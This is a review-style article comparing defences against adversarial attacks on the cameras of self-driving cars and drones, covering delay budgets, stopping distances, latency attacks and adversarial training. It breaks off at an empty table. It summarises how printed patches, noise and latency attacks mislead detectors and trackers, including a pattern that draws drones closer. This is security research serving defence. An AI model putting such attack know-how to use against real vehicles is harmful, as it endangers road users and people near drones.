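# Adversarial defences for self-driving vehicles and drones, compared on speed, adaptability and explainability

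## What do adversarial attacks do to a self-driving vehicle or drone?

Self-driving vehicles and camera drones recognise their surroundings with neural networks, programs that learn from labelled pictures to identify pedestrians, cars and road signs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene in front of the camera, or to the image after capture, that makes the network give a wrong answer. The change may be faint noise across the whole image or a printed sticker on a stop sign. Three of the main types of defence are adversarial training, input pre-processing and ensembles of models. On a moving machine, a defence has to work quickly enough to leave time to brake. It may also face attacks unlike any seen before, and people may need to find out what happened.

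### From the camera to the brakes

A driving camera typically delivers about 20 frames a second. Each frame goes to an object detector, a network that returns a list of objects, each with a class label ("stop sign"), a bounding box and a confidence score. A tracker then links detections of the same object across successive frames and bridges short gaps. The planner chooses a path and a speed around the tracked objects, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A sticker on a stop sign changes the image the detector receives. If the attack works, the detector leaves the sign off its list, and the later stages operate normally on the wrong list.

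A self-driving car can still stop for an object that its detector misses in one frame, because the tracker keeps a record of objects across frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule, in which the tracker creates a track after an object is detected in H consecutive frames and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a detection. Baidu's driving software Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and the open-source Autoware uses 3 and 5. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, six frames cover about 4 metres of road. The attacker therefore has to cause enough consecutive misses to delete the track, and the track must be gone when the car reaches its minimum braking distance, around 15 metres at that speed, after which a new detection comes too late for the car to stop in time.

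The same team simulated the whole driving system, with a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a production-grade speed controller. They used detection rates measured on real printed signs, filmed from 45 metres down to 4. None of the five combinations of published attack and detector caused a stop-sign violation at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, although the most successful attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames. For example, YOLO v3, a detector from a widely used fast family, still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres despite the patch. At that rate, the chance that any given frame starts a run of six misses is below one in a million. The real chance is probably a little higher, because the simulator dropped each detection independently, whereas real neighbouring frames look alike and a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next.

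Wang and colleagues then designed patches to account for how the vehicle behaves, concentrating on the distances at which the car can still stop. Violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the new patch hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres, and the car passed the stop line in every run. At 25 mph, where the car can brake later, the patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and even a further improved version caused a violation in only one run out of ten. Low speed can also help the attack. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software with its own simulator tests, found that stop-sign patches that worked well at close range failed at higher speeds because the software was still tracking the sign from earlier detections. At 10 mph, the patches hid the sign for enough consecutive frames that the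 software deleted the track.

Cars on sale can keep a sign in memory for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. In three of them, the software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed its position, even when the experimenters had removed the sign a minute earlier. The team then tried three published attacks meant to hide signs from the software, in 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Twenty-eight combinations failed in every run, and the other two worked only on the stop sign in a single model. Each combination was run three times, at 5 mph, in sunshine, on a car-park roof, and the team checked whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked. They also designed the attack patches on public networks rather than the cars' own, so an attacker who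 had taken one particular car apart could do better.

A drone that follows a person uses a different chain of processing steps, and errors reach the motors more directly. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that keep their distance by keeping the target's bounding box at a constant size. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracker draw the box too small. The software interprets a shrinking box as a person walking away, so the drone flies closer, and the next frame starts from the shorter distance. On a drone the researchers had built, with a tracker they knew, the attack always brought the drone within range of capture, sensor attack or collision. They also demonstrated it on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir without access to the software. The target stayed in the drone's view throughout, so a check for lost objects would not have detected the attack.

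### Faint noise and printed patches

The oldest definition of an adversarial example concerns an image x with the correct answer y and a network f. An attacker looks for a second image x′ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second condition limits how much the attacker can change the image. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the difference between the two images, and ε is the largest difference allowed. With p = ∞ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance between the images, and with p = 0 it is the number of altered pixels. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a review of 237 papers, gives 0.03 as a typical limit for p = ∞. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

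An adversarial patch follows another rule. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on a patch defence, writes it as

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

where r is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, z is whatever the attacker chooses to print, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the attacker's content replaces the scene; outside it every pixel stays as it was. As *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) points out, the attacker may change the pixels in that region by any amount. What limits a patch is its area. The paper that introduced the idea, *Adversarial Patch* (2017), used this freedom to make a conspicuous pattern that works in any scene, so that somebody can print it without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or what else will be in view.

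A good score against bounded noise is weak evidence of safety on the road, because a network that resists every change below 8 brightness steps may still fail against a sticker that turns white pixels black. *Adversarial Patch* warned of this, and the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) excludes patches because they follow a different threat model.

The two kinds of change also tend to be made in different ways. A digital attack alters data inside the system, so the attacker needs access to it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a drone that sends its camera images over Wi-Fi to a controller on the ground. An attacker who controls the link can add faint noise to each image and so change the velocity commands that the controller sends back. A physical attack changes the scene that the camera records. It needs no access to the machine, but it has to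 work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and the attacker controls only part of the scene. A passer-by may mistake the result for graffiti or decoration.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that does not exist. In a mislabelling attack, the detector still finds the object but assigns it the wrong class, for instance labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The 2025 survey of detector defences describes Daedalus, a digital attack that fills the image with false detection boxes until 99% of the detections are wrong, and related attacks that add boxes to slow the detector down. Other attacks target depth estimates and driving models that can read text on a sign.

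A car's memory of signs it has detected makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to make a fake one appear. A hiding patch has to work on every stretch of the approach, because one good look is enough for the car to remember the sign, while a fake sign has to work on only one stretch. Wang, Xie and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into stretches long enough for the car to memorise a sign. The chance of hiding is the product of the success rates on all stretches, and the chance of appearing is 1 minus the chance of failing on every stretch. With five stretches and a success rate of 80% on each, hiding works in 33% of approaches and appearing in more than 99.9%. The model assumes that the stretches are independent, which is doubtful for a single patch seen in the same light, but the direction of the effect does not depend on this assumption. Applied to measurements of one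 published method on networks it had not been built for, the model gave success rates of 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses the standard division into white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the network itself and can calculate which pixel changes disrupt it most. A black-box attacker has at most its outputs. One who can see the confidence scores, or only the labels, can improve an attack by trial and error. One who can see no outputs has to rely on transfer, building the attack on a similar network and hoping it also works on the target. The tests on commercial cars used transfer.

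An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. Such attacks are the hardest test for any defence, and early proposals often failed it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, succeeded every time against networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks less sensitive to small changes. Attacks that predate a defence are an easier test than those a determined opponent would design.

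### Where the three families of defence act

Adversarial training changes a network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Developers apply adversarial attacks to the training images and train the network to give the correct answer anyway. On the road, the network then runs exactly as an ordinary one would.

In input pre-processing, a filter or a second network compresses, masks or rebuilds each image before it reaches the detector. The detector can stay as it is, but every frame goes through an extra step.

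An ensemble runs several networks on the same frame and combines their outputs into one answer, using a rule such as a majority vote. An attacker has to mislead enough of the networks at once to change that answer.

Researchers also work on separate alarms that flag suspicious inputs, and on certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a given input. They often combine these with the three families.

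### How researchers count success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of frames in which the attack achieves its aim. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. Suppose a camera films a stop sign for 100 frames and the detector finds it in 96, a clean accuracy of 96%. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the detector misses it in 70 frames, an ASR of 70%. A defence reduces the misses to 20 but also blurs the picture, so the detector finds the clean sign in only 91 frames. The defence has lowered the ASR by 50 points and clean accuracy by 5. The vehicle has this lower clean accuracy whenever it operates, even if it never encounters a patch.

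Some of the 70 misses would have happened without any patch, and papers do not always subtract them, which can greatly inflate the attack success rate. The 71.2% in the simulator study by Wang, Luo and colleagues is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector never found even the clean sign. Calculated the same way, the "attack success rate" for a clean stop sign would be about 66%.

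Detectors can also report objects that are not there, so they need a further measure. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false boxes. Suppose a scene has two stop signs and the detector draws three boxes, which from most to least confident are correct, false and correct. At the first correct box, all the boxes so far are right, so precision is 1.0. At the second, two of the three are right, so precision is 0.67. The average over the two real signs is 0.83. If a patch hides the second sign, that sign contributes zero and the average drops to 0.5. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes of object. In the variant mAP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover.

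Neither ASR nor mAP accounts for the order of frames. An attack that fails in the far half of the approach and succeeds in the near half has an ASR of 50%. Against a car that memorises signs, this attack would never hide a real sign, because the car would already have detected it, but it would always plant a fake one. Some studies therefore measure what the vehicle does. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which generates fake signs, reports the share of trials in which the vehicle stops for one.

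### What a defence has to deliver on a moving machine

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues judge defences on four criteria: real-time response, adaptability to novel attacks, interpretability and resource efficiency. They score each defence from 0 to 1 on each criterion, using published results and their own judgement, without testing the defences against one another. Real-time response and resource efficiency both concern the time and computing resources a defence needs, so they can be combined, leaving three criteria. Each needs a tighter definition to be useful for comparing defences.

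Efficiency here refers to how much time, memory and power a defence adds, on the vehicle's own computer, to what the undefended detector already uses. The added time counts towards a deadline, the latest moment at which the controller can still use the result. The computation needed for training is counted separately. The review rates adversarial training high for real-time response and low for efficiency. Both ratings are reasonable, because the extra computation is done in the data centre before the car leaves the factory.

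A defence can be adaptable in two senses. It may resist attacks its designers never saw, without any change, or it may fail at first but allow a quick repair, so that the fleet is safe within a day rather than after months of retraining. The review's scale combines the two, with full marks for robustness to unseen attacks and half marks for a modular, partly adaptable design. A defence can do well on one and badly on the other, and an operator who expects a new patch every month will care about quick repair at least as much as resistance to unseen attacks.

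Interpretability is what a specific person can learn from the defence in the time available. The review's scale rises from minimal logs, through scores and visual displays, to explanations that use recognisable examples or concepts, but it does not specify who will read them. A safety driver with a second to react can use little more than a warning light. A remote assistant may have time to look at the frame with the suspicious region marked. An investigator can study the stored images for weeks, provided the vehicle kept the original frame as well as the cleaned one.

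## How much time can a defence take?

A car keeps moving while its computer works, so every millisecond that a defence adds makes the car travel farther before it reacts. Whether that extra distance is safe depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how far away the hazard was when it came into view.

### From light to brake

The delay begins before any network runs, while the camera exposes a frame and a chip turns the raw signal into a picture (sensing). Any pre-processing defence runs next, followed by the detector (inference), the tracker and planner (planning) and the brakes, which take a moment to engage (actuation). An ensemble lengthens inference, while adversarial training adds no time on the road.

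*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports timings from small electric passenger vehicles in commercial service. The computer took 164 milliseconds (ms) on average to turn sensor input into a control command. Sensing took almost half of this time, planning took about 1%, and perception, mainly object detection, took most of the rest. The command then took about 1 ms to cross the vehicle's data network, and the mechanical parts took about 19 ms to react. That makes 184 ms in total, without any adversarial defence.

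A breakdown like this can leave out the wait for the next frame. If a child steps out just after the camera has taken a picture, the camera doesn't capture the child until the next frame, 50 ms later at 20 frames a second. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), a study of fast drones, counts the interval between frames as part of the delay for this reason. The tracker may add more delay. Apollo's rule of four consecutive detections adds another three intervals, or 150 ms, before a new object gets a track.

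### Stopping a car

The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop has two parts:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the total delay and a the deceleration under braking. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes engage, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second. With firm braking of 6 m/s² it needs 16.1 m to stop once the brakes engage, and each 100 ms of delay adds about 1.4 m. The 184 ms that Yu and colleagues measured would add 2.6 m, for a total of 18.6 m.

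Rearranging the formula gives the time available for a hazard that appears at distance D:

t = (D − v² / (2a)) / v

For a hazard 20 m ahead, the car needs 16.1 m to brake and covers the remaining 3.9 m in 282 ms. If the undefended system has a delay of 184 ms, that leaves 98 ms for a defence. At 30 m, a defence would have more than 800 ms. At 18 m, the car could not stop in time even without a defence, and any delay the defence added would make the impact harder. The time available for a defence therefore depends on the distance to the hazard, so a designer has to choose the nearest hazard for which the car must still be able to stop.

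A low frame rate can delay a vehicle's reaction by more than the processing time of one frame, because the tracker may wait for several detections before it confirms an object. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a small YOLO detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact Nvidia computer used in robots and vehicles. The detector processed 66.9 frames a second alone and 5.4 as a continuous ensemble of ten models. The time per frame rose from 15 ms to 185 ms, or from 1λ to about 12λ, where λ is the undefended detector's time for one image. If the tracker waits for four detections, the ensemble needs about 740 ms to confirm a new object, while the single detector, fed by a camera at 20 frames a second, needs about 165 ms. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 8 m in the extra time. A developer could require fewer detections, but the tracker would then produce more false tracks.

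Some vehicles can brake without waiting for the main computer. In those of Yu and colleagues, radar and sonar signals bypass it and can trigger braking within 30 ms. At their typical speed of 5.6 m/s, the braking distance alone is about 4 m, so the vehicles can stop for an object 4.1 m away, compared with 5 m when braking relies on the camera. This makes a slow camera defence less dangerous around solid obstacles. It doesn't help with a hidden stop sign, because radar cannot read the sign and the road ahead may be empty.

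### Stopping or dodging with a drone

For a drone it is often more useful to ask how fast it can safely fly. If its sensors can detect an obstacle at range s, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − a·t

A drone with 10 m of sensing range and 5 m/s² of braking has a top speed of 9.8 m/s if the total delay is 50 ms. The top speed falls to 9.0 m/s at 200 ms and 6.2 m/s at one second. A defence that adds 150 ms to the 50 ms system would lower the drone's top speed by about 7%.

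*How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) analyses a robot that must reach its target as soon as possible, keeps its forward speed and avoids static obstacles by moving sideways. In a simplified version of the problem, the drone has to shift sideways by a distance r before it reaches the obstacle, which takes √(2r/a) seconds after the delay. Its highest safe speed is then s / (t + √(2r/a)). For a shift of half a metre, with the same range and acceleration as before, the two manoeuvres compare as follows.

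| Total delay | Highest speed if the drone brakes | Highest speed if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 9.8 m/s | 20.1 m/s |
| 200 ms | 9.0 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 6.2 m/s | 6.9 m/s |

The same extra 150 ms now reduces the top speed by 23%. The true limits are lower, because a quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* extends the analysis by Falanga and colleagues to include this rotation time.

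Delay also matters more on an agile drone. One that can brake at 20 m/s² loses 14% of its top speed to the extra 150 ms, twice the share that the gentler drone loses. IEEE Spectrum's article on Falanga's work described a similar pattern. Event cameras, whose pixels register changes in brightness as they happen rather than once per frame, offered surprisingly little advantage in delay at lower speeds but promised more as drones became faster and more agile. McNabb (2020), in *Sense and Avoid for Drones*, put the reaction times of existing autonomous drones at tens of milliseconds and reported that a Zurich team had reached 3.5 ms with event cameras. A defence that takes 50 ms per image could cancel all of that gain.

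### Where the 100 ms deadline comes from

Papers on driving computers often require a response within 100 ms. An influential source for this figure is *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Regulators had set no limit, so Lin and colleagues started from human reaction times. A driver's fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 ms, and a self-driving car ought to be faster. They concluded that the system should process current traffic conditions within 100 ms and at least once every 100 ms, and noted that specifications from Mobileye and Udacity agreed.

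The 100 ms deadline is a comparison with the fastest human reactions. A typical driver takes 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, according to the same paper, so a computer that needs 300 ms would still be much faster than most drivers. Unlike the stopping formula, the deadline does not depend on speed or distance. It covers the whole process from sensor data to driving decision, so a defence that takes 90 ms per frame would leave only 10 ms for detection, tracking and planning.

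Recent work uses time limits that differ by more than a factor of ten. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite one study with a limit of 30 ms for highly automated cars and another with 100 to 500 ms. They point out that the industry's levels of automation do not set a universal deadline for perception, and that the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and control policy. A limit near 30 ms roughly matches the interval between frames of a camera running at 30 frames a second, so software that meets it can keep up with the camera. The longer limits are closer to a reaction time. A defence that takes 40 ms can miss the 30 ms limit and still meet the longer ones, so a paper that calls its method "real-time" should state which limit it used.

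### Why average frame rate is the wrong test

Frame rate measures how many results a system produces each second, but not how old each one is. Yu and colleagues set a target of ten control commands a second for their vehicles, although each command took an average of 164 ms to compute. This is possible because the stages overlap, with the detector working on the next frame while the planner handles the current one. A pre-processing defence with its own chip could add 80 ms of delay without lowering the frame rate, but at 50 km/h the car would travel another 1.1 m before it reacted.

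An average also hides slow frames. Suppose a defence takes 20 ms on 99 frames and 300 ms on the hundredth. The average is 22.8 ms, which a paper could report as 44 frames a second. During the slow frame the car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h, and any frames that arrive in that time must wait or be dropped.

Lin and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a real design. They ran detection and tracking on a graphics processor (GPU) and localisation, which works out the car's own position, on an ordinary processor. On average, localisation took 40.8 ms and the design met the 100 ms deadline. At the 99.99th percentile, the time that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds, localisation took 294.2 ms and the design missed the deadline. At 20 frames a second, one frame in 10,000 means one about every eight minutes.

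Computing time in the vehicles of Yu and colleagues averaged 164 ms, but the slowest observed time was 740 ms. The vehicles could avoid an object 5 m away on an average frame but needed 8.3 m on the slowest. Yu and colleagues illustrate this variation, or jitter, with localisation, which took longer when the scene changed a lot between frames. Slow frames may therefore cluster in busy traffic, where delays are most dangerous. The 740 ms is also only an observed maximum, whereas Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that somebody has proved or established by exhaustive testing. Few measurements of neural networks meet that standard.

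Tasks that share a processor also slow each other down. When Yu and colleagues ran localisation and scene understanding on the same GPU, scene understanding took 120 ms. It took 77 ms after they moved localisation to a separate programmable chip. A defence that takes 20 ms on an idle GPU can therefore take longer in the vehicle, so a fair test runs it alongside the vehicle's other computing tasks.

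For such a test, Gu and colleagues recommend recording the slack of each frame, which is its deadline minus its finishing time. A negative value means a missed deadline. They also ask for the share of missed deadlines, the longest run of consecutive misses and the time the system needs to recover. The longest run matters particularly on a vehicle with a tracker, because the tracker can bridge one late frame but may delete an object after six in a row. The consequences depend on the fallback rule, since a car that slows down when its perception is late is in less danger than one that continues with an old image.

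### Memory, power and hardware

Timings from a desktop GPU are a poor guide to speed on a vehicle's own computer. Yu and colleagues tried a Jetson TX2, at the time a high-end embedded module, but depth estimation, detection and localisation together took 844 ms, so they fitted a desktop-class GPU instead. Cars also carry several cameras, and a defence would have to run on every stream it protects. Lin and colleagues assumed eight cameras, each with its own copy of the computing hardware. Higher resolution also uses up spare capacity. Some of their designs met the deadline at 1080p, but none did at 1440p.

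Faster hardware draws more power. Yu and colleagues' vehicles use 600 watts to drive and another 175 watts for sensors and computing, which shortens a 10-hour battery charge to 7.7 hours. A second server, perhaps to run a defence, would shorten it by a further 0.3 hours when idle, and at full load the charge would last about 6.5 hours. In a larger car, computers in the cabin also need cooling. Lin and colleagues estimated that 100 watts of computing requires another 77 watts of air conditioning. For a Chevrolet Bolt, one processor and three GPUs would reduce the range by 6% on their own and by 11.5% with storage and cooling included.

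Memory can rule out a defence before speed becomes an issue. Wu and colleagues use a second network to generate the members of their ensemble. The standard form of that network would have needed 635 million parameters for a small YOLO detector. At two bytes each, they would take up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory that the vehicle's other programs also need. A redesign cut the network to about 10 million parameters.

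### Attacks on the deadline itself

An attacker can also cause delay directly with a latency attack, which makes the computer do so much extra work that its answer comes too late, even if the answer is correct.

Attacks that slow a detector usually target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the clean-up step at the end of many detectors. A detector first proposes many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes those that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the time this takes as constant for small numbers of candidates and proportional to their square above a threshold, where ten times as many boxes take a hundred times as long. The attacker adds faint noise that raises the confidence of thousands of boxes containing no object, and spreads them out so that NMS does not delete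 them. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) uses the same weakness against cars that share sensor data by radio.

Published slowdowns vary widely. Overload, a digital attack, reportedly made processing a single image up to ten times slower. Groundswell, also digital, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time on a desktop GPU rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms because NMS is one step among several. That version also hid most of the real objects. A stealthier version that preserved 64% of them took 24 ms, within its 30 ms design limit.

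EVADE, an independent evaluation discussed by Gu and colleagues, suggests that such attacks matter little in practice. Its team tested four attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that they did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know the exact detector. The team also calculated that, with NMS on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured two attacks that pushed processing time above 33 ms even on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The results are compatible because the EVADE team examined whether the car would react late, while Wang, Wang and colleagues examined whether the detector would fall behind the camera.

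Newer detectors work without NMS, and their running time hardly depends on the picture. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrackFlood* that an attacker can overload the tracker instead, because it has to compare every detection with every existing track. They tested the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin with a deadline of 33 ms. Noise of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 made detection and tracking together 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and caused no missed deadlines. At 32 steps, which is much easier to see, another tracker became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. The attacker in these tests knew the detector and could alter the digital image, so a printed pattern on the road would probably cause less delay.

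A cap on the number of boxes can limit the delay, but its effect depends on where it is applied. A common setting in YOLO software limits how many detections NMS outputs. This reduces the tracker's work but not that of NMS, which has already processed all the candidates. A cap applied before NMS limits its work too, but one set too low discards real objects in a crowded street. Even with a cap, the tracker can fill up over time because false tracks persist from frame to frame. With 300 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, it could accumulate up to 9,000 tracks.

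Wang, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training instead. Their method, Underload, trains the detector to ignore the noise so that fewer false boxes reach NMS. During training they add noise mainly to the background, where false objects are easiest to create, and raise the detector's score for whether a region contains any object. They also measure how many candidate boxes the intended hardware can process in the time left after the main network runs, and continue training until the detector produces fewer boxes than that under attack.

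On a Jetson Orin NX, attacks had slowed the detector to 13 frames a second, and Underload restored it to 43, cutting the time per frame from 77 ms to 23 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 0.7 m in the 54 ms saved. The lost frames are probably the greater danger, because a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers more than twice as many as the attacked detector can process.

Retraining the detector to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on clean images, and the loss is much larger on driving scenes than on everyday photographs. For a small YOLO v5 detector, mAP50 on clean images fell from 0.73 to 0.69 on a general photo collection, but from 0.51 to 0.35, almost a third, on the Berkeley driving dataset. Under the Overload attack, the retrained detector kept up with the camera again and scored 0.27 on the driving images, against 0.05 without the defence.

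## What does adversarial training give, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy, as it did with Underload. The size of the loss depends on which attacks the developers train against, how hard the scenes are and what the network has learned beforehand.

### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training tries to keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

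min_θ E [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y the correct answer, δ the attacker's change, S the set of allowed changes and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the answer worse. PGD moves all the pixels a small step in the harmful direction and repeats:

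xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, α is 2 and one pixel of a stop sign has a brightness of 100. The attack can then set that pixel to any value from 92 to 108. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 103. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, PGD moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection returns to 108.

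After the last step, the developer gives the network the attacked image with its original label, "stop sign", and updates the weights to lower the loss. The developer then creates new attacks against the updated network for the next batch of images, because a fixed set of attacked images would become easier as the network learned them.

If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. PGD cannot prove that it is, because a stronger attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. But their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

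### The cost of training

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each weight update. Adversarial training with a k-step attack adds k more pairs of passes, one to compute the gradient at each step, so training takes about k + 1 times as long. With ten steps, a two-day training run would take about three weeks. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) likewise estimate that two or three steps make training three or four times as long.

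The simplest way to reduce computation is to build each attack in one large step from a random start, which takes only twice as much as ordinary training. "Free" adversarial training reduces it further by using a single backward pass to calculate the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updating both. It repeats each batch several times to strengthen the attack, and makes fewer passes through the whole dataset to compensate. The total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

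Li, Chen and Hu compared free training with the full ten-step version on Faster R-CNN, an accurate but fairly slow detector. On a dataset with 20 kinds of object, free training gave an mAP50 of 0.697 on clean images and 0.322 under attack. The ten-step version scored 0.689 and 0.324, but needed roughly ten times as much computation.

Training against patches can take more computation, because the developer also has to decide where to put them. One earlier method for classifiers tries t positions and then takes k attack steps. On an image with n objects, it would need n(t + k) pairs of passes, or 200 if all three numbers are ten. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by placing a patch at random and using a single gradient to find its most damaging parts. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight desktop GPUs, compared with 34 hours for free training against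 faint noise alone.

### Boxes, classes and patches

A detector's loss adds up two errors for each object in the image:

L = Σᵢ ( L_class,ᵢ + L_box,ᵢ )

Many YOLO detectors add a third loss term for objectness, the score for whether a region contains any object. An attacker can raise any of these terms, and a change that moves a box may leave its label unchanged. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, therefore made two attacked versions of each image, one aimed at the labels and one at the boxes, and trained on whichever gave the larger total loss. Later researchers added a version aimed at objectness, or weighted the loss so that common classes such as people did not dominate it.

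These refinements seem to matter little. When Li, Chen and Hu tested Faster R-CNN under a strong attack on the labels, Zhang and Wang's method scored 0.182, the class-weighted method scored 0.191, and simply attacking the total loss during training scored 0.190.

To train against patches, developers replace δ with M ⊙ δ, where M is a patch mask, and allow much larger changes inside the patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 64 brightness steps, compared with 4 for their faint noise. They also varied the patch's position within the object's box, because the detector could otherwise learn to use the patch to locate the object.

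The share of training objects that carry patches also needs to be chosen carefully. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, gave each person in the training images a 25% chance of carrying one. A detector trained with too many patches may treat the pattern as part of a person and report people who are not there, while one trained with too few learns little resistance.

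### No extra time on the vehicle

Adversarial training changes the weights but not the number of calculations, so the trained detector still takes 1λ per image and needs no extra memory or power. This advantage is greatest on an embedded computer that already runs close to its limit, because it lacks the spare capacity that might let a desktop GPU keep up with the camera while running a slower defence.

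A small network may not be able to learn from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A larger detector can provide that capacity, but it needs more computation for every frame.

Li, Chen and Hu found a way to avoid this in some detectors. They deepened the backbone, which extracts visual features, and shrank the head, which turns those features into labelled boxes. Faster R-CNN became slightly more accurate on both clean and attacked images, and its speed barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.6 frames a second. That is still too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second, even though the tests used an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

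Adversarial training has been studied less on faster detectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues left the YOLO family out of their tests because nobody had published adversarially trained backbones for it. Much of the best evidence for this defence therefore comes from detectors that an embedded computer would struggle to run in real time.

### Why clean accuracy falls

*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* cites Tsipras and colleagues, who argued that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited training data. In a simplified example of this conflict, a network has to tell stop signs from speed limit signs using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is right 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it. Each weak clue is a number that averages +0.03 for stop signs and −0.03 for speed limit signs, with random variation of about 1.

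A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer for more than 99.8% of images. An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 turns an average of +0.03 into −0.03, and the network is then wrong almost every time. To withstand this attacker, a network must ignore the weak clues. It is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower than that of a network that uses them.

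The example proves that a conflict can exist, but it depends on the strong clue being wrong 5% of the time, and road scenes may not resemble it. A person can read a stop sign with or without faint noise, so the sign's shape and lettering must contain enough robust information for both cases. On this view, much of the loss comes from networks that are too small or trained on too few examples. Li, Chen and Hu cite theoretical work showing that robust training needs more data than ordinary training.

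Researchers still disagree about whether a model must lose accuracy on clean inputs to gain robustness to attacks. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, calls this trade-off intrinsic to robust training. Li, Zhu and colleagues regard it as an open question for patches and other physical attacks. The Det-AdvProp method improved a detector's accuracy on clean images by training it on attacked ones, but the detector resisted only weak noise. The method kept separate internal statistics for clean and attacked images.

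### How much accuracy detectors lose

The measured losses range from about one point to sixteen.

| Detector | Attack used in training | Clean test images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
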